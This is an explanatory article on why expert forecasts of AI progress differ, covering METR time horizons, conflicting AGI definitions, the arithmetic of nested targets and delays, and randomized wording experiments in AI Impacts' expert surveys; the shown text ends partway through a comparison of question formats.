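# Comparing expert forecasts of AI progress that measure different things

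## What forecasts of AI progress measure

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers gather these estimates by surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, and building models that extrapolate from past trends. Governments, investors and AI companies use the forecasts to plan. The forecasts are about very different events, but people often compare the dates as if they were all for the same event.

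The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel of AI experts, run from April 20 to May 11. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for broadly human-level AI that each source defines differently, the median year was 2050. The same panel answered both questions in the same survey, so the twenty-year gap comes from the difference between the questions.

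### The parts of a forecast

A forecast has a target, the event or quantity it is about, and should have resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. The forecaster spreads probability over the possible years. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and it is usually the only part of the forecast that appears in headlines.

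The Institute's figure of 2050 is a forecast of when a commercially available AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecast resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Experts first gave the probability that this would happen before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then named the year on the assumption that it would. On that assumption, they put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

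A person who held exactly those median views would give AGI, in the Institute's sense, only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). For that chance to be 50%, the conditional probability must reach 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if it rises steadily between the 2050 and 2065 points. A reader who missed the condition and took 2050 as the experts' date would therefore be about seven years too early, even without any disagreement about what AGI means.

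### Narrow and broad targets

Forecasts of AI progress can have narrow targets, which people can read off a specific test or benchmark, or broad ones, which concern general ability or effects on society. Broad targets can differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, including doing most economically valuable work, matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and automating nearly all of AI research.

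Two examples in the table below need some background. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, implied a particular score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. A commenter in a thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, found that models were at 75% and needed to reach 85% by the end of the month to match the scenario. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes "strong progress" toward the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which has a target and a date like a forecast.

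| Kind of target | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 85% on SWE-bench | The published score |
| Time horizon | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | A measurement by the evaluation group METR |
| List of tests | One system passes every test named in an AGI question on the forecasting platform Metaculus | A pass on each test |
| Automation of one occupation | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Largely the company's own measurements |
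| Automation of all tasks | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No agreed test |
| Economic growth threshold | Transformative AI, in the version that requires growth to speed up tenfold | Economic statistics, after a delay |

Names can mislead even in the middle of the table. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern," which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a narrower role than the junior colleague the name suggests. The growth forecasts at the bottom of the table are difficult for a different reason. Growth depends on what firms, workers and regulators do with AI, so a forecast of tenfold faster growth is partly a forecast of their decisions.

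### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is one of the narrower measures, and many recent forecasts use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). Benchmark scores were rising quickly, but it was unclear what they meant for real work, so the paper proposed using human working time as the unit because it is easy to picture.

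METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, under the current procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then fits a logistic regression that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The fitted curve is S-shaped, high for short tasks and low for long ones. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

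The odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*), which is always shorter than *h*. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. The 80% horizon, as tdo quoted it from METR's report, was 25 minutes. These two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of success on an eight-hour task.

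"An eight-hour time horizon" is an incomplete forecasting target unless it specifies a success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about two and a half doublings longer than its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continues and the curve relating success rate to task length stays equally steep, a forecaster who requires 80% success should expect to wait about 17 months longer than one who requires 50%, even if they agree about everything else.

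A 99% success threshold would be closer to what an employer would want, but in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that using one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If broken tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The measure has moved quickly since the spring survey. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The work-week figure may refer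 to 50% success, so it does not settle the experts' question. But going from three hours to eight takes only 1.4 doublings, or about five months at the new pace and ten at the old one, so the experts' median forecast of 2030 looks years too late.

Time horizon measurements are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which amounts to between four and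 nine months on a trend this steep.

Extending the trend is riskier than reading the current level, because equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project. An employee who knows the project well would often be faster. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on work that OpenAI and Google staff had given to AI. At the same 80% success rate, the time horizons on in-house work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google.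 Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap of that size is about five doublings. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take two to four hours, far less than a work week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

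METR says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. But The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite METR's chart as proof that AGI is close, and executives who have changed strategy because of it.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasts also date different stages of AI progress, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Societal transformation starts when the effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at scale. In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major labor impact until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating a capability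 and the economist is dating a transformation that could come fifteen years later.

Whether fifteen years is a sensible gap is a separate question. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues use this contrast to argue that old lags may not hold for software, and they add that capable AI could speed up its own deployment. Their warning is fair, but the factory figure measures the delay before productivity rose, while the ChatGPT figure counts users. Fast uptake shows that getting the product to people is no longer the slow part, but it doesn't show much about how long firms take to reorganize their work, which the economist's forecast depends on.

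Even the capability stage can be hard to date. A controlled test can show that a model does well on a narrow task, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can verify the broad abilities people worry about most. A developer may also keep a system in-house for legal or strategic reasons.

### Scoreable targets and important ones

Forecasters pick narrow targets because they can soon check their accuracy. On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within seven weeks, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Forecasters can't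 correct a prediction for 2050 that quickly. But even a narrow target can be hard to measure precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Decision-makers want to know about jobs, growth and security, so a software time horizon is of little use to someone planning schools or pensions. The definition of AGI also matters to them. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues also consider narrower markers useful as warnings. For instance, if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, planners who assumed a slow timeline should revise it.

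It is hard to make a forecasting question both broad and checkable. Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check, and writing them narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes prediction-market dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute kept its AGI target broad and let a majority of its panel decide the outcome, so the result depends on how the members read the definition.

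Another reason to expect narrow targets to be met early is that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which a computer can't check in the same way. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work is unknown, and any forecast that uses benchmark results to predict economic effects has to make an assumption about it.

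Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but they also report that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. This raises the question of how much of a decades-long gap between two headline years comes from definitions, and how much comes from who answered, when, and in what format. It also raises the question of how to compare forecasts fairly if their targets differ.

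## What differing definitions imply by logic and arithmetic alone

Different definitions account for part of the gap between two forecasts. If one event requires another, it can't happen first. If one target lies further along a trend than another, a forecaster can calculate how much longer the trend will take to reach it. This reasoning can't date anything by itself, but it shows which sets of forecasts contradict themselves and how far apart two dates should be when the forecasters differ only in their target.

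### Targets that require other targets

Suppose event B cannot happen unless event A has also happened. Every possible future in which B has happened by year *t* is then a future in which A has happened by *t*, so for every year

P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*).

B's probability can't reach 50% before A's does, so B's median year can't be earlier than A's. The same is true of the years when they reach 25%, 75% or any other level.

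A forecaster who breaks this rule will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Say she gives A a 30% chance of happening by 2040 and B a 40% chance. She should then be willing to sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if A happens by 2040, and to buy one for 40 cents that pays a dollar if B does. These trades leave her 10 cents down, and she can't recover the loss, because whenever the B ticket pays her a dollar, she owes a dollar on the A ticket.

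The rule also applies to a group's median or mean, as long as the same people answer both questions. If different people answer, a violation may only mean that the two groups disagree. Conditional questions can also make consistent forecasts appear to break the rule. Suppose A has a 30% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100, while B has 25% and 30%. These forecasts are consistent with the rule. But if the survey asks for each event's year assuming it happens by 2100, the chance by 2040 becomes 83% for B and only 33% for A, so B's median year is earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AGI question in this conditional form, so its median of 2050 must be converted to an unconditional one before it can be used in such a test.

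Some targets are defined so that reaching one means another has also been reached. An eight-hour time horizon at 80% success guarantees a horizon of at least eight hours at 50%, because the success rate on METR's fitted curve falls as tasks get longer. Among the stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, transformation implies deployment and deployment implies capability, but only if all three concern the same capability, since a weaker system could transform the economy first. If two targets are nearly equivalent, like high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor in surveys by the research group AI Impacts, their median forecasts should almost coincide.

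In other pairs, one definition seems stricter, but either could be met first. Sarma and colleagues list one definition that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another, from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, that requires it to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The first standard seems higher, but it leaves out physical work. An AI that can't do manual work could meet it and still fail the second, if enough professions involve such work. An AI with average human ability at everything would meet the second but fail the first.

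An AI that meets the Institute's definition of AGI would outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation, so it would very probably manage eight-hour software tasks too, although the definition allows it to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each job. An eight-hour time horizon doesn't imply AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly software. The definitions therefore almost require the horizon to arrive no later than AGI, and the experts' medians, 2030 for the horizon and 2050 for AGI, are in that order. The definitions don't determine how long the gap should be.

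### Lists of criteria

A target that requires every item on a list is met only when the last item is achieved. Its probability by any given year can't exceed that of the least likely item and may be far lower.

Suppose four items each have a 50% chance of happening by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of having all four by then is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If either all four happen or none do, it is 50%. A forecaster who gives only the four separate probabilities hasn't said which of these she believes.

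The items in AI forecasts are probably partly correlated, because the same computing power and research methods drive many abilities at once. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of four items has a 90% chance of happening by 2030 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each item still has a 50% chance overall. If the items are otherwise independent, the chance that all four happen by 2030 is about 33%.

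The same reasoning applies to the median year. For four independent, equally likely items to have a 50% chance of all being achieved, each must have about an 84% chance. If the forecast for each item is a bell curve centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years, each reaches 84% in 2035. The median for the whole list is therefore five years later than the median for each item, even though the forecaster is no more pessimistic about any of them.

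The Institute's AGI question combines two criteria, one for ability and one for cost. The ability criterion covers every mainly non-physical occupation, which makes it a very long list of requirements, but it is considerably easier to meet because it requires only 90% of the tasks in each job and so can be met without the hardest tenth. A question that requires one system to pass every test, like the Metaculus question in the table above, adds a further condition, because different systems might pass the tests years before any single system passes them all.

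An average score doesn't show how far the weakest domain still has to go. The definition of AGI that covers ten cognitive domains comes with a percentage score, which Sarma and colleagues give as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Extending that trend to 100% could give too early a date, because gains in the easier domains can raise the score quickly while a weak one, such as long-term memory, takes longer to reach full marks.

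A definition that any one item on a list can satisfy is at least as likely to be met by a given date as the most likely item. If four independent items each have a 50% chance of happening by 2030, the chance of at least one is almost 94%. Planners who follow Sarma and colleagues would revise a slow timeline if AI either completed multiweek software projects or automated more than half of AI research. That revision should come earlier than the median date for either event.

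### Thresholds on a trend

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, raising the bar by a factor of *k* adds

*d* × log₂(*k*)

months to the wait. The logarithm counts the doublings. A bar four times higher takes two more doublings, and one a thousand times higher takes about ten.

The 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. It must double 1.37 times to reach eight hours and 5.75 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the measure in January, gives three others, depending on where the fitted trend begins. These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

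| Doubling time | From 3.1 to 8 hours | From 3.1 to 167 hours | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend from 2019) | 8.8 months | 37 months | Mid-2029 |
| 131 days (trend from 2023) | 5.9 months | 25 months | Mid-2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 4.9 months | 21 months | Early 2028 |
| 89 days (trend from 2024) | 4.0 months | 17 months | Late 2027 |

Even the slowest of these trends reaches a working month in 2029, before the year the median expert gave for eight hours. The 3.6-month trend reaches eight hours in October 2026, which roughly agrees with the work-week horizon Faisal reported in November. If that figure is for 50% success, and the 50% and 80% horizons are as far apart as they were for GPT-5, the 80% horizon was already about seven hours.

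An error in the starting level affects the gap between two targets less than it affects either date. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. At the current pace, models would then reach every threshold one to two months earlier, but they would still reach a time horizon of one working month about 16 months after reaching eight hours. An error in the doubling time does change the gap. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

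A forecast can depend more on the choice of doubling time than on anything else. When Cotra made her January forecast, the trend from 2019 implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. With the doubling times METR had then, the same calculation gives about 26 hours for the trend from 2023 (165 days) and about 62 hours for the trend from 2024 (109 days), which is well above her 80th percentile of 40 hours. Two weeks after her forecast, METR revised its set of tasks, and those doubling times fell to 131 and 89 days.

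The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for a working month then falls from 21 months to 16. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the wait rises to 26 months. The wait for eight hours stays at about five months in both cases, because it takes fewer than two doublings.

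A bend in the trend also changes the time between the dates that two definitions give. Going from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes another 13 months on the steady trend, about 6 on the accelerating one and about 25 on the slowing one. Two forecasters can therefore agree on both definitions and still disagree about how far apart the dates should be. In March 2025 METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since then suggest that the trend has bent upward, although part of the bend may come from the tasks.

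The easy stretch Fithian found runs from about 2 minutes to 30, and elsewhere difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. METR's trends from 2023 and 2024 both begin with models in or near that stretch, such as GPT-4 at under four minutes, so they may overstate the pace on longer tasks. The formula is better supported for the climb from three hours to eight, which lies outside the stretch. It has little support at a working month, which is much longer than most of the tasks in these data.

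Differences between kinds of work can also be expressed in doublings. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in several domains but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in the weakest domain is a thousandth of the horizon in software, a target that includes both arrives about ten doublings after the software target. That is three years at the current pace and more than five at the pace since 2019. This assumes that the weakest domain's horizon keeps growing at the same rate, which is doubtful for work that can't be scored automatically.

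### Delays between milestones

A broad milestone often follows a narrow one after a delay, for instance while firms reorganize their work. The date of the broad milestone equals the date of the narrow one plus the delay, but its median date generally doesn't equal the narrow milestone's median date plus the median delay.

Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040. She gives the delay before it affects the economy a 60% chance of lasting 2 years and a 40% chance of lasting 20, whenever the capability arrives. Her medians are 2028 and 2 years, which add up to 2030. The four possible outcomes are:

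| | 2-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in 2028 | 2030 (36%) | 2048 (24%) |
| Capability in 2040 | 2042 (24%) | 2060 (16%) |

The chance of an economic effect by 2030 is 36%. It passes 50% in 2042, so her true median is twelve years later than the sum. An early effect requires both an early capability and a short delay, while either a late capability or a long delay can make the effect late.

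Averages do add, so the average date in the example is 2032.8 plus 9.2 years, or 2042. But there is no average date if the event might never happen, which is one reason forecasters report medians. Medians add in special cases, such as when the capability's date and the delay are independent and each follows a bell curve, or when a later capability always means a longer delay. In the example, that second pattern would make the median 2030. The pattern is plausible if whatever speeds up AI research also speeds up adoption. The opposite is also plausible, since firms may be better prepared for a capability that arrives late.

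AI forecasts often have long tails on the late side. In the Institute's AGI forecast, for example, the median is 11 years after the 25% point and 15 years before the 75% point. If both parts have tails like this and are independent, adding their medians will usually give too early a date for the broad event.

Subtracting medians is just as unreliable. The forecaster above has medians of 2028 for the capability and 2042 for the economic effect, which are 14 years apart, but her median delay is two years. In the example from Sarma and colleagues, the researcher's forecast of 2030 and the economist's forecast of 2045 are therefore compatible with many beliefs about the delay besides 15 years.

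A definition may leave unclear which AI system is the first to meet it. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses transformative AI, meaning AI that "precipitates" a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause such a change and the AI of 2026 would take one. The change would come in 2027, through the later system. Transformative AI would then have arrived in 2026 if "precipitates" means actually causing the change, but in 2025 if being able to cause it is enough. Some forecasters think current AI would eventually transform the world, so on the looser reading they believe transformative AI is already here.

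### Dividing up a gap

Definitions are one of six things that can separate two published dates.

| Part | What may differ |
|---|---|
| Definition | The event, and the rules for deciding that it has happened |
| Respondents | Who answers |
| Survey date | What they could know when they answered |
| Question format | A probability by a fixed year, or a year at a fixed probability |
| Aggregation | How the answers become one number |
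| Stated conditions | What respondents should assume |

The Institute's spring 2026 survey shows how much the other parts can matter, with median forecasts nine years apart on a single definition. For eight-hour software tasks, the median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and 2037 for the public. The date of an answer could matter even within the survey, because the longest 80% horizon rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20 to 3.1 hours by May 8. People who answered in the last few days could have seen one more doubling than those who answered first.

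The same individual forecasts can produce different group forecasts, depending on how they are combined. If three people put the chance of an event happening by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, their median is 20% and their mean is 40%.

Conditions are easy to overlook because respondents may assume their own when a question doesn't state them. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends telling respondents whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first, and whether to forecast when an event becomes feasible or when it happens. It also suggests specifying whether they should give their own impression or one that accounts for other people's opinions, and sometimes whether to assume that safety concerns don't slow progress.

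The share of the gap that each of the six parts explains can depend on the order in which an analyst removes them. Suppose an optimistic group expects a doubling every 4 months and a cautious group expects one every 12. A narrow target is 2 doublings away and a broad target is 8. The optimistic group expects to reach the narrow target in 8 months and the cautious group expects to reach the broad one in 96, a gap of 88 months.

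If an analyst starts with the optimists' forecast and changes the definition first, the forecast moves from 8 months to 32. The definition then accounts for 24 months of the 88-month gap, and the respondents account for the other 64. If the analyst changes the respondents first, the forecast moves from 8 months to 24, so the respondents account for only 16 months and the definition for 72. Both calculations are correct, but the definition's share is 27% in the first and 82% in the second. The order matters because the two effects multiply, since a higher bar adds more months when progress is slow.

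The Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders, assigns 48 months to the definition and 40 to the respondents. Comparing ratios instead makes the order irrelevant, because both groups expect the broad target to take four times as long as the narrow one, and the cautious group expects to wait three times as long as the optimists for either target. Both methods need dates for the two missing combinations, the optimists' for the broad target and the cautious group's for the narrow one. With all six parts and two settings for each, there are 64 combinations and 720 possible orders, and a pair of headline years supplies only two of the combinations.

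## Survey experiments that vary the wording at random

Researchers can test the effect of wording by splitting one group of experts at random and giving each part a different version of the question. This provides a comparison that two headline years alone do not. If everything else in the survey stays the same, any large gap between the answers comes from the wording.

The main experiment of this kind is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The survey team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of those with working email addresses, 15% (2,778 people) replied. To keep the survey short, the team sent most questions to random subsets of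 respondents. One subset of 1,714 people forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and another of 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL).

### Two similar definitions, 69 years apart

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

Under the FAOL definition, an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do the work better and at lower cost than people. FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations, so that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to that standard. Both groups read instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

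The second definition refers to an occupation as "the task." AI Impacts (2022) labeled the questions on occupations "HLMI via jobs" in its questionnaire, so it meant them as another way to get the same forecast. If every occupation is a large task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL can't come later than HLMI. But in all three published surveys, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

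| Survey | Median year for HLMI (answers) | Median year for FAOL (answers) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table gives the year when the average curve reaches 50%. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is smaller in years at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. But measured from the survey date, the wait for FAOL was 3.5 to 4 times as long as the wait for HLMI at both 10% and 50%.

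Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people choosing the question about jobs. Both groups came from the same pool in the same weeks, each was split about evenly between the two question formats, and their answers were combined using the same rule. Of the six parts of a gap listed earlier, only the definition and the stated conditions differ. Chance could make one group more cautious than the other, but with hundreds of people in each, it is very unlikely to produce a gap this large, or gaps in the same direction three times.

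Too few people skipped questions to undo the randomization. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question in the FAOL block about automating the job of AI researcher. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers of people who named the year for a 50% chance. Their median answer for HLMI was 20 years, which was only the 15th percentile of the answers for FAOL.

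The 2016 survey shows the same pattern within groups that disagree strongly with each other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation in 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and full automation in 169. The gap between the two forecasts was 74 years in the Asian group and 95 years in the North American group.

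### Why the answers differ

The two groups' questions differed in the definition, the questions that came before it, and a condition about disruption. Random assignment shows the combined effect of these differences, but not how much each contributed. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and they offer several possible explanations. A former AI Impacts employee goes through them in the post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and finds none completely satisfactory. Other answers in the survey help narrow down the explanations.

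Only the HLMI group was told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." This condition should make forecasts earlier, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and only the condition separates the forecasts. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance was 50% within 40 years for HLMI and 10% within 50 years for FAOL. If *p* is the chance that science goes undisrupted for 50 years, the chance of FAOL by then is at least 0.5*p*, so *p* can be at most 20%. Researchers would therefore have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely. This calculation simplifies by treating the two medians as one person's views, but even a less extreme figure would be hard to believe. The former employee also doubts that most respondents read the questions closely enough to notice that the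 FAOL question lacked the condition.

Another possible explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when AI would be adopted when they answered about FAOL. The phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest a change in workplaces. But if this explanation is right, researchers expect firms to keep employing people for about seventy years after machines can do every job better and more cheaply. A commenter on the post argues that competition would prevent this, since a company that kept a human chief executive would lose business to one that had automated the position.

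The forecasts for single jobs also suggest that the phrase is not the main cause, because the gap appeared in them before respondents were asked about labor as a whole (FAOL). Respondents first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. According to the post, the forecasts for surgeon and AI researcher were later than those for any of the survey's 39 individual tasks. The latest of those tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, was forecast to be 27 years away. HLMI was forecast to be only 24 years away, so respondents expected both occupations to be automated after machines could do every task.

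The forecast for the mathematical problem is odd for the same reason. Solving such a problem is a task, yet its forecast date was three years later than the one for all tasks. The two forecasts may not contradict each other, because most people who forecast HLMI did not get the mathematics question. The problem might also be beyond human mathematicians, in which case machines could outperform people at every task without solving it.

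"Task" and "occupation" may also bring different things to mind. The survey gives little support, though, to the idea that people think of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, so that FAOL has to wait for better robots. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare, where some jobs need skilled hands, with 56. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before HLMI.

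A more promising version is that people think of a task as narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities. That is close to the former employee's best guess, and the forecasts about AI research fit it well. Respondents thought that AI could replicate a machine learning study in 12 years, and that in 19 it could carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Yet they put the job of AI researcher more than 27 years away, so they seem to have thought the job involved much more than producing good papers.

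The earlier questions probably matter too. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had estimated when four jobs would be automated and tried to think of one that would be among the last. This is good preparation, because FAOL arrives only when the last job can be automated. Nothing prompted the HLMI group to look for the hardest task. AI Impacts' write-up of the first survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, reported that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" HLMI forecasts. But the comparison behind that statement also changed the definition, so we can't tell from it whether the job questions were responsible.

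The individual tasks could have had the opposite effect if respondents treated the fairly easy examples they saw as typical and so gave too early a date for "every task". This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2016 the survey team put HLMI near the start and the narrow tasks later, and the gap was already 77 years.

A further random split could separate these explanations. Some respondents would estimate dates for the four jobs before estimating one for HLMI, others would answer about FAOL without any lead-in questions, and both groups would get the same condition about disruption. The former employee suggests asking some people both questions, and also checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI, which the existing data might already show.

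The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds a third way to estimate a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI answer is better, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

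Sarma and colleagues cite the question about full automation as an example of a framing effect, in which different wording changes the answers without changing the substance of the question. That description is right if the two definitions describe the same event. If respondents understood "task" narrowly, however, they were forecasting two different events, and the gap comes from how they interpreted the definitions. In either case, two sources can use almost identical definitions and still report dates decades apart, so matching the written definitions is not enough to make forecasts comparable.

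### Asking for a year or for a probability

The same survey contains a second experiment. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person used one format throughout. The formats are logically equivalent because respondents give points on the same probability curve in both, as Grace and colleagues explained in the 2016 study. In practice, people give later forecasts when the years are fixed.

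Adamczewski's raw medians make it possible to compare this effect with the effect of the definition.

| | Respondents name the year for a 50% chance | Respondents give a probability for a set period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

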